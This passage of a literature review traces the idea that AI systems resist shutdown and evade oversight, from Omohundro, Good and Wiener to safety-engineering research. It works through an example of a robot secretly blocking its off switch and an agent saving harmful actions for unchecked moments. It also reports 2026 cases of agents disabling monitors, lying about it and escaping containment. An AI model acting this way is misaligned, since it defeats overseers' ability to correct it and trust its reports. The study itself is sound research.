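The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave claim 6 its best-known early form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. He presented the paper at a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence. In a short talk there, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined a robot with the harmless goal of playing chess and argued that it would resist shutdown, copy itself to other machines and steal resources.

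Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument about shutdown to a single step. A robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, even if it has no fear of death, because it can't play chess once someone has turned it off.

An example with invented numbers shows how the choice could arise. The robot scores each plan by how many games it expects to play. Its owner intends to switch it off tonight after ten more games. If it blocks the switch, it can play 98 games by morning, but if it tries and fails, the owner will switch it off at once and it will play none.

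| Plan | Chance of success | Expected games |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | – | 10 |
| Block the switch while the owner watches | 20% | 19.6 |
| Block the switch while the owner is out of the room | 50% | 49 |

The robot waits until the owner leaves and then blocks the switch, although neither the owner nor the switch is part of its goal. Secrecy scores well only because it makes success more likely. If every way of blocking the switch worked less than a tenth of the time, leaving the switch alone would score highest, and the robot would seem perfectly obedient.

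Similar reasoning leads to other instrumental subgoals. More computing power and better software would improve the robot's play, so it has a reason to acquire computing power and rewrite its software. It also has a reason to protect its goal. *Rational agents have universal drives*, a 2013 text on Omohundro's website, gives the example of someone who tries to make the robot play checkers as well. The robot would resist, because playing checkers would mean playing less chess.

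The argument holds only if the robot's model of the world includes the switch, some action available to it affects the switch, and its goal extends beyond tonight. If the owner had asked for exactly ten games, the robot would gain nothing by staying on. An ordinary chess program can't plan to avoid shutdown, because it considers only positions on a board. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018) makes the general objection that a program's goals have no meaning outside the search space its designers defined. The objection is sound for chess programs and for the plant controllers that Bainbridge studied, but it is weaker for an AI agent that can use a computer much as an employee does, because the settings that control how it is monitored may be on that computer.

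Omohundro also argued that an advanced system would pursue its goals consistently because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Suppose a man prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay $10 for each move to a city he prefers. Every round trip costs him $30 and leaves him where he started. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that can't lose resources this way must behave as if it were maximizing some numerical score. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove their inconsistencies and come to behave this way.

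But the theorem doesn't specify what the score measures. A robot that preferred any outcome in which it obeyed its owner to any in which it didn't would be just as consistent as the chess robot. Resistance to shutdown follows only if the goal concerns results in the world and gives too little weight to obedience. Claim 6 therefore depends partly on claim 5, that people give machines the wrong instructions.

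### A program that looks safer than it is

In a 2014 post on safety engineering for AGI, MIRI applied this reasoning to inspections. An AGI needs an accurate model of its surroundings, including its programmers, to solve problems well, so it can choose actions for their effect on what the programmers believe. For example, a program might predict that passing a safety inspection would serve its goals, and so select behavior that makes it look safer than it is. MIRI cautioned that such deception requires only a calculation that somebody's false belief would be useful, and need not resemble a human lie.

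MIRI acknowledged that AGI is in many ways an extreme case of ordinary software problems, but argued that engineers who think only in terms of conventional software will overlook hazards like this one. Such hazards limit what engineers can learn from testing. If a radiation machine has a fault that randomly causes an overdose in one test in 100, an engineer who runs 300 tests has a 95% chance of seeing at least one overdose. But a program that misbehaves only when it calculates that nobody is testing it will behave well in any number of tests, unless some are realistic enough for it to mistake them for ordinary use.

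The machines in the four safety researchers' best-known cases could not do this. Bainbridge's automatic controller and the Therac-25 gave people a false picture, but neither kept track of what anyone believed. The parts that surprised the operators at Three Mile Island had no goals. Sheridan wrote about operators who feel enslaved by a computer, but he was describing their feelings, not a goal the computer had.

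MIRI's post cites research on testing autonomous aircraft and verifying software, but none of the four safety researchers. So when MIRI called AGI "a fundamentally new kind of safety challenge", it was comparing AGI mainly with the problem of checking that software meets its specification. Leveson had argued since the 1980s that safety requires more than meeting a specification. But comparing AGI with the accidents she studied would still have supported MIRI's point about deception.

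MIRI also discussed the hope that very intelligent machines will turn out to be good. John Storrs Hall had conjectured this in 2007, partly because more intelligent people commit fewer crimes. MIRI cited Nick Bostrom's answer that an AI has no particular reason to arrive at human values such as compassion. The correlation between intelligence and crime in people is weak evidence about machines, because people share many motives and a machine may have none of them.

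### Self-improvement and permanent loss

The main argument for a very fast loss of control comes from Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. In a passage that Vernor Vinge quoted in *Technological Singularity*, Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it.

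The explosion that Good thought would "unquestionably" follow depends on how hard each improvement is to make. If the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns will fit into four years. If each takes 10% longer because the easy improvements come first, the tenth will take nearly five years, and people will have much more time to react.

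*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier essay by Good (1962), considered whether machine intelligence might reach a ceiling and suggested that it probably would not. Good also noted that a "selfish" machine might not wish to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. This comes close to the idea that a machine would protect itself, but Good treated it as an obstacle to progress, not as a danger.

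Omohundro's argument about resources would explain the scale of a catastrophe, as self-improvement would explain its speed. Space, energy and matter are useful for almost any goal, and a system whose goal doesn't include people has no reason to leave any for them. According to Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas about AI risk, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Good had written by 1959 that handing science over to machines might lead to "the extermination of the human race".

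The safety researchers studied accidents that left people able to investigate and make changes. Leveson's hazard analysis is meant to work before an accident, but it draws on what engineers learned from earlier ones. If claim 7 is right, nobody will be able to apply the lessons of the worst accident. Perrow came closest to this concern when he argued for abandoning nuclear weapons because of the catastrophe they could cause, although nuclear weapons don't improve themselves or act to prevent disarmament.

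### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

Claims 6 and 7 seem less new given the work of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common assumption that people can always control the machines they make. He pointed to an IBM program that learned checkers from its own games and, after 10 to 20 hours, could beat the man who had programmed it.

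Wiener argued that designers and operators lose any effective understanding of how such a machine reaches its conclusions. Even if they can understand it in principle, they may do so only long after it has finished its task. He compared operators in this position to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because they don't sense the position of their limbs. Similarly, people might have the power to turn off a fast machine but not know until too late that they should.

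Wiener also warned about the purposes given to machines. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output might bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that controlled nuclear weapons would be far more dangerous. It would have to learn from war games, because humanity would probably not survive enough real nuclear wars to teach it. If the rules for winning a game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that if people can't interfere effectively with a machine once it is running, they should be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire.

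Wiener's article therefore covers claims 2, 3 and 5 in four pages, 23 years before *Ironies of Automation*. Wiener also recognizes that trial and error is useless if the first error could destroy humanity, which is part of claim 7.

Wiener comes closest to claim 6 when he compares machines to slaves. Slave owners wanted slaves who were both intelligent and subservient, but he thought nobody could be completely both. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their less intelligent Roman masters, and he expected something similar as machines improved. He reaches the conclusion of claim 6 but doesn't give its mechanism. A slave has human reasons to resist a master, whereas Omohundro's robot resists being turned off only because it couldn't then play chess. Wiener's fast machines keep running because people are slow to stop them, not because they resist being stopped.

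Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* four months later. In extracts reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insisted that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified.

Samuel's subsidiary intentions are very close to what AI-risk writers call instrumental subgoals. He found it reassuring that they came from the programmer. Omohundro argues that a machine can derive a dangerous subgoal, such as avoiding shutdown, from a harmless goal without making any mistake, so a machine's intentions can be unsafe even though, as Samuel correctly said, they come from the programmer.

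Samuel held for decades to his view that AI was not a threat to man, which he stated in *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962). In 1964 he told *Fortune* that people would stay on top because they would have to understand how to do something before they could instruct a machine to do it. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports that he allowed one exception. Someone might build a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people, but he thought this about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. That exception has become more important, because developers now train large artificial neural networks to do things that nobody knows how to write down as instructions.

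In draft comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and regretted that he had not lived to see that his fears were largely unjustified. The computers of 1981 gave Samuel good grounds for this view, but Wiener had warned about what would happen as machines became more capable. Two decades of safe but limited machines were weak evidence against that warning.

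Some AI-risk writers knew Wiener's article. Sotala and Yampolskiy cited it in their 2015 survey, but Muehlhauser's timeline, which runs from 1863 to 1993, includes neither the article nor Samuel's reply. In a comment below the timeline, Muehlhauser wrote that he had hoped to find a good idea in the older literature that was new to him, but had not found one. Another LessWrong user found Wiener's article separately and posted passages from it, struck by how strongly they overlapped with the forum's discussions of AI risk.

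### Good's warning about the off switch

Good's 1970 article *Some future social repercussions of computers*, published in a journal of environmental studies, addressed the suggestion that people could simply cut the power to an ultraintelligent machine. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, advise that they be well paid, and choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could later replace the operators with robots and have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people should watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians.

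Good anticipated that a machine might prevent its own shutdown, and he said so clearly enough for a reader in 1970 to understand. He also described how it might do this in more detail than Omohundro did in his talk. But in this passage he did not explain why a machine would try to stay on. A reader could accept everything Good wrote, assume that only a badly designed or power-hungry machine would behave this way, and still feel safe with a chess robot. Omohundro's argument also applies to machines with harmless goals, such as playing chess.

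Novelists had combined most of the same elements. Muehlhauser's timeline describes Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), in which a program breaks into computers, improves itself, seeks resources, and fakes its own death to grow in secret. The behavior in claim 6 was therefore an old idea by the time Omohundro gave his talk, and his contribution was a general argument for expecting it.

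Good proposed an association to study the dangers, and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980. The idea of a machine that resists its overseers appeared in print before any of the four safety researchers published their main books. It came from mathematicians and novelists writing about future computers rather than from studies of working control rooms.

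### One more controller?

A safety researcher might reply that claim 6 needs no new theory. In Leveson's terms, the chess robot is just another controller whose designers left a safety constraint out of its goal. The owner is also a controller, and her process model is flawed because she doesn't know what the robot will do when she leaves the room. This explains how harm can arise without malice. It also suggests putting the switch where the robot can't reach it, a remedy that doesn't depend on the robot's goal.

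The reply is less helpful about the robot's own process model, because that model may already be accurate about everything, including where the robot's owner is. Better feedback could have prevented many of the accidents Leveson studied, but it would only help this robot choose the right moment to act.

The switch also has to stay out of the machine's reach. Omohundro expected an intelligent system to treat barriers as problems to solve. For instance, if its designers gave it an aversion to changing its own code, it might build another program to do the work. Whether a barrier holds depends on the machine's capability, so an engineer can't rely on earlier tests if the machine has since improved.

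A machine that looks for gaps also makes backups less useful. Suppose two employees each check nine in ten of an agent's actions, chosen independently at random. Only one random mistake in 100 will escape them both. But an agent that could tell which actions neither employee would check could save anything harmful for those.

Computer security engineers have long planned for opponents who look for gaps. Lampson's 1973 note on programs that leak information, which Sotala and Yampolskiy cited, is an early example. MIRI saw a hopeful precedent in research on covert channels (hidden routes for passing information), because researchers had studied them decades before anyone saw one in real use. But the intelligent opponent in security is usually a person who has written or taken over a program. Claim 6 gives a reason a program might become an opponent without anyone intending it.

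### Evidence from 2026

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, divides oversight into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use, and investigating incidents afterward. Recent findings give some reason for concern about all three.

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) gives more detail. One agent, which had instructions not to send messages on the company's chat app, switched off security alerts while fixing a testing system. Three days later, another removed its monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it had not.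 OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off. The company did not consider the two incidents its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. The agents might have followed their instructions too zealously, which would be an example of claim 5, or they might have had a tendency to evade monitoring, which would support claim 6. The agent that switched off the alerts may have treated them as messages it was not supposed to send. The other agent's denial may have been a mistake about what it had changed. Either way, the programmer got a false answer to a question that any investigation would begin with.

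Researchers could help separate the two explanations by giving agents similar jobs in which the monitor does not interfere with the work. An overzealous agent would have little reason to disable the monitor, while an agent with a tendency to evade monitoring might still do so, especially if the job offered a forbidden shortcut. Two incidents are not enough to show which explanation is right, and nobody can work out how common such behavior is without knowing how many jobs OpenAI's agents had done.

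AISI's December 2026 report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. The program in MIRI's 2014 example would need to recognize an inspection to behave differently during one. A model that considers the possibility so often may have part of that ability, although AISI's figure doesn't show that the model behaved better because of its suspicion.

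If the model also suspects a test 96% of the time during ordinary work, the suspicion can't help it tell when nobody is checking, and might even keep it behaving well. If it rarely suspects a test then, its good conduct in an audit is much weaker evidence of how it will behave after release.

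## When AI-risk researchers began to use safety research

AI-risk writers used the name "safety engineering" several years before they drew much from the field itself. Their reference lists show roughly when that changed and what they took, but not how closely they read the work they cited.

### A title without the references

In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox (2012) proposed a new field called "AI safety engineering". Their roughly 90 references include nothing by Bainbridge, Sheridan, Perrow or Leveson. Most are about machine ethics, philosophy or AGI, and the closest to engineering are a few papers by Diana Spears on ensuring that adaptive software agents behave properly. Yampolskiy and Fox took their precedents from biology and medicine instead. They cited the 1975 guidelines on genetic engineering and the boards that review experiments on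 people, and suggested similar boards for AI research.

Yampolskiy and Fox also had a reason to doubt Leveson's kind of engineering, although they did not discuss her work. They thought simple constraints on behavior were worthless against an AI smarter than people, because it could find a way around them. Safety would have to come from the machine's own goals and last through thousands of rounds of self-improvement, ideally with a proof of safety each time. Leveson's constraints are supposed to hold whatever the controller is trying to do. The objection doesn't apply to weaker machines, for which they recommended confinement as a stopgap.

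One of their proposals for a confined AI avoids Bainbridge's impossible task of checking a superior adviser by asking the AI only questions to which a wrong answer does little harm. Suppose a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to test, and asks the AI which to try first. If the AI gives the wrong answer, the cure arrives three years late. Nobody has to judge the AI's reasoning, because the scientist devised both cures and will test them anyway. The restriction rules out most of the questions for which people would want such an adviser.

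Yampolskiy and Fox quoted the 1995 manifesto of Ted Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, for the idea that people might gradually hand over control. Kaczynski predicted that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better. Eventually the decisions would become too complex for people to make, and switching the machines off would be suicidal. His prediction is close to claims 1 and 2, about handing over decisions and failing to check them.

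Yampolskiy and Fox thought Kaczynski had misunderstood the danger. In their view, superintelligent machines with the wrong goals would probably wipe people out rather than dominate them, and depending on machines with the right goals would be no worse than depending on modern farming. But people who have stopped checking a machine, or have lost the skill to check it, may not find out that its goals are wrong. Bainbridge and Sheridan would have been better sources on that problem than Kaczynski.

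### From transparency to accidents

In 2013 Muehlhauser wrote MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, about how well people can inspect different kinds of AI. He cited none of the four safety researchers, but he drew on engineers who had studied AI in systems whose failure could kill someone. One reported that such engineers distrust even very accurate neural networks, because nobody can prove that they will perform well on every input. Another, John Fox, had warned in 1993 that hazard analysis, testing and formal verification all require designers to predict the conditions in which a system will operate. Muehlhauser thanked Fox for his feedback, so at least one safety specialist was talking to MIRI by then.

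Muehlhauser discussed human factors mainly in a footnote, which mentioned that a confusing display had contributed to an American warship shooting down an Iranian passenger aircraft. He asked, as an open question, how much of a system's transparency depends on the interface people use to inspect it. Human-factors researchers had studied displays for decades but had not settled this question for AI.

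Three years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) set out five research problems concerning accidents in machine learning. Announcing the paper, Olah (2016) wrote in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that most earlier discussion of AI safety had been very hypothetical and speculative. That was a fair description of much AI-risk writing, but not of Leveson's accident reports. *Concrete Problems* does not cite Bainbridge, and its review of neighboring research communities mentions neither human factors nor system safety. The review mentions engineers who had formally verified an aircraft collision-avoidance system, but adds that formal verification is often not feasible for modern machine learning.

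Amodei and colleagues nevertheless came across some of the same problems. They warned that machines controlling industrial processes can cause harm that people can't necessarily correct or oversee, which was Bainbridge's subject 33 years earlier. To limit a robot's side effects, they considered comparing its actions with what would happen if it did nothing. They pointed out that doing nothing isn't always safe, since a robot carrying a heavy box can't simply stop. Leveson's chemical reactor similarly overheated because its computer left all the settings alone in the middle of a change.

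But they also wanted a general penalty for disturbing the environment, which Leveson's method doesn't provide. An engineer can list the main hazards of one reactor, but a cleaning robot might damage countless things that nobody thought to list. The simplest version, which penalizes any departure from the starting state, would make the robot resist changes caused by people or by nature. They left the problem unsolved.

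Yampolskiy's work shows the change most clearly. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, still looked to cybersecurity for ideas, but Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, based their method for assessing AI systems largely on Perrow's theory. They also cited Bainbridge's point that operators of highly automated systems pay less attention and understand less, but did not cite Sheridan or Leveson.

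Williams and Yampolskiy reviewed 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures and found some malicious intent in only eight. The AI itself could be seen as the malicious party in two of those, one of which involved a video-game opponent that exploited a bug. For each system they assessed, they recorded how quickly it acts, how well people can see what it is doing, how often people check, and how easily they can correct it. They also rated coupling and complexity, for which Perrow had not provided a scale.

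Their examples show how much these ratings depend on hindsight. They rated HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, at level 2 for its potential to escape control. They acknowledged that anyone rating it before the mission would have rated it zero, because its engineers considered it perfectly safe. They wrote that Microsoft could have prevented its chatbot Tay from publishing hate speech in 2016 by having a person check every message. Hate speech is easy to recognize, so this might have worked for a while. But they did not ask how long the checker would keep reading carefully, even though they had cited Bainbridge on inattention.

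*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, is a general survey that draws on Perrow. It divides the risks into malicious use, an AI race, organizational risks and rogue AIs. Perrow appears under organizational risks, which are accidents caused by the complexity of AI systems and of the organizations that develop them. Rogue AIs have a separate section, so Perrow's 1984 theory supports only one part of the survey's argument.

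### Whether AI researchers still neglect safety research

In January 2025 a group of 96 experts published the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of general-purpose AI. Dobbe (2025) replied within days in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. He objected that the report's definition of a system covers models, filters and interfaces but leaves out the people who use them. He also thought the experts treated safety as a matter of producing reliable outputs.

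Dobbe illustrated Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety with two examples. A facial-recognition program can be highly accurate and still do great harm if a government uses it to persecute people. An AI weather forecast can be wrong without endangering an aircraft, because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. He concluded that nobody can call a general-purpose model safe without knowing how people will use it, and that simpler systems may be better for many safety-critical jobs.

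The charge of neglect is only partly fair, as Dobbe himself acknowledged. The experts define system safety and recommend it at the start of their chapters on managing risk, though not in their summary. They also discuss competitive pressure and how little governments know about the companies' models. The dispute is therefore more about how much priority these subjects should get than about whether the experts knew of them.

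Some AI-safety researchers think the two fields already have a lot in common. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) compares research on making AI robust and predictable with similar work in aviation and nuclear power, and traces the formal verification of AI to the verification of ordinary software and hardware. These connections are real, but many of the examples concern reliability, which Dobbe thinks AI researchers confuse with safety. The two groups could also have similar concerns without having read each other's work.

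Others accept the older methods only in part. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* warns against relying on them alone, because an AI model learns how to control its behavior during training and stores the result in numbers that people can't interpret. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) grants that many technical projects count as safety engineering, but argues that defining the whole field this way would exclude other work aimed at preventing harm from AI. MIRI (2014) had called AGI a unique challenge because it could pursue goals in a wide range of situations. These are good reasons not to replace AI-safety research with hazard analysis, but they aren't reasons for a company to avoid using both.

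In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common measure of a model's accuracy), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) are more critical than Dobbe. They describe six lessons from past disasters that AI developers have yet to learn: organizations underestimate risks, reward growth over safety, work in a constant rush, suppress bad news, assume that safe parts make a safe whole, and leave operators to take the blame.

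One of their cases is Silicon Valley Bank. Its risk department ran a test that showed the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates, and then changed the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen. An AI company could make the same mistake by revising a safety test that its model had failed. Sometimes a test is faulty, so the important question is whether anyone independent has to approve the change.

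Kroll and colleagues cite Perrow on accidents in which every part works as intended, and Leveson for a method for finding such dangers in advance. They use Bainbridge to argue that people make poor backups for automation. For instance, if a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, the hospital may blame the nurse who was supposed to catch the error.

Kroll and colleagues also describe a remedy that large technology companies use to keep their websites running. Managers decide in advance how much downtime they will accept, and delay new features once a service has used up its allowance. A target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Setting the limit beforehand makes it harder for managers to argue later that a particular launch is too important to delay. They note that the method tolerates some failures, while safety engineering tries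 to prevent certain losses altogether. The method works partly because downtime costs the company money, whereas an AI accident may mostly harm people outside the company.

### What safety researchers made of AI risk

Perrow and Sheridan published their main books before most AI-risk writing appeared, so they could not respond to it in them. Among the researchers who now apply their ideas to AI, Kroll and colleagues have read some of the AI-risk literature and largely dismiss it. They fault Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Hendrycks for treating AI as so new that safety has to be reinvented. They also refuse to discuss risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, or risk from hypothetical future inventions, because they think this distracts from harm in real systems.

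Kroll and colleagues' criticism of writers who start from scratch fits Yampolskiy and Fox well. It fits Hendrycks less well, because they cite a 2021 paper and his 2023 survey uses Perrow. Their refusal to discuss risk from AI also creates a problem for their approach. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation combined several software flaws to escape containment and broke into working systems at another company, Hugging Face. The escape happened in a real system with engineers, managers and deadlines. A safety researcher who wants to explain it has to consider both what the agents were trying to do and how the company supervised them.

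### Drift inside AI companies

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI companies are becoming less careful. They take the phrase "normalization of deviance" from sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers had seen damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights, but because each shuttle came back safely, managers gradually came to see the damage as acceptable.

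The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers warned that freezing weather might make its seals fail. By then NASA expected anyone who wanted a delay to prove the launch was unsafe, when it should have required proof that the launch was safe. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts. The managers who approved the launch believed it was safe and had followed the proper procedures.

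Barkett and colleagues identify four causes of this kind of drift: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, information that doesn't reach the people who need it, and weak independent oversight. They argue that AI companies have all four. For example, Boeing's own employees did much of the official safety certification for the 737 MAX, and AI companies largely write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies. Of the four safety researchers, they cite only Perrow.

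These conditions could make drift likely, but they don't prove that it is happening. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that a company revising its safety policy may be lowering its standards or learning from experience. They suggest comparing the dates of many revisions with those of other events. It points to drift if companies mostly loosen their rules after a competitor releases a new model, and to learning if the changes follow new evidence about safety. An investigator could learn little from a single revision, because a competitor's release and new safety evidence can come in the same month.

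The three disasters Barkett and colleagues studied can't show how often drift ends badly, because they chose organizations that had already failed. Many other organizations work under pressure for years without a catastrophe. AI companies also talk about these dangers much more openly than Boeing or NASA did. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness of a risk doesn't help much if the incentives stay the same.

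Williams and Yampolskiy had summarized a related idea in 2021, from a 2009 article in which Samir Shrivastava, Karan Sonpar and Federica Pazzaglia tried to reconcile Perrow with the researchers who study high-reliability organizations. Staff gradually depart from written procedures because they find quicker ways to work, and usually nothing goes wrong. Then an emergency requires everyone to coordinate closely again, and they are out of practice. On this view, high-reliability theory describes the organization before it drifts and Perrow's theory describes it afterward. For example, an AI company might require two people to review each change that an agent makes. If one of them has been signing for both, the company may discover in a crisis that the other no longer understands the code.

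Barkett and colleagues also connect drift to permanent loss (claim 7), because a large enough AI disaster might leave nobody able to investigate and make reforms, as people did after *Challenger*.

### Why the two literatures stayed apart

The reference lists and texts of five works give a rough picture of the contact since 2012.

| Work | Year | Which of the four it cites, and for what |
|---|---|---|
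| Yampolskiy and Fox | 2012 | None |
| MIRI, on transparency | 2013 | None |
| Williams and Yampolskiy | 2021 | Perrow on complexity and coupling, Bainbridge on inattentive operators |
| Kroll and colleagues | 2026 | Perrow and Leveson on accidents without failed parts, Bainbridge on human backups |
| Barkett and colleagues | 2026 | Perrow on Three Mile Island and organizational failure |

None of these five works cites Sheridan, but five are far too few to represent the field, and Kroll and colleagues write as critics of AI-risk research. Perhaps writers find it easier to borrow a theory of disasters than a scale of who decides what. Sheridan's ideas may also have become so familiar, through phrases such as "human in the loop", that people use them without knowing where they came from.

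Dobbe attributes the technical emphasis in AI safety to the dominance of computer scientists, who turn to the tools they know. Kroll and colleagues add that a change to a model is easier to measure than a change to an organization. A researcher can show that a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests, but it could take years to show that employees have become more willing to report problems. Kroll and colleagues also quote a 2024 study by Ahmed and colleagues, which found that the AI-safety community had "converged around a narrow set of technical solutions" and did not engage with work from outside the community.

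The two groups also had different publishers and funders. Skitka wrote up her automation experiments for NASA, and a national nuclear laboratory published the review of clearer displays, so both had practical reasons to concentrate on pilots and plant operators. The Singularity Institute published a version of Yampolskiy and Fox's paper, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity, funded part of the work on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Yampolskiy and Fox called for new journals and conferences devoted to AGI, which would have helped a small field grow but given its members less reason to publish where safety engineers might read them.

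Timing probably mattered too. In 2012 AI-risk writers were mostly discussing machines that did not exist, and few companies were trying to build them. Theories about accidents and organizations became much easier to apply once there were AI accidents to investigate and large AI companies to study. This may explain when Perrow's work entered the AI-risk literature. It explains Bainbridge's absence less well, because Yampolskiy and Fox had already proposed in 2012 that trained experts review the questions people put to a confined AI.
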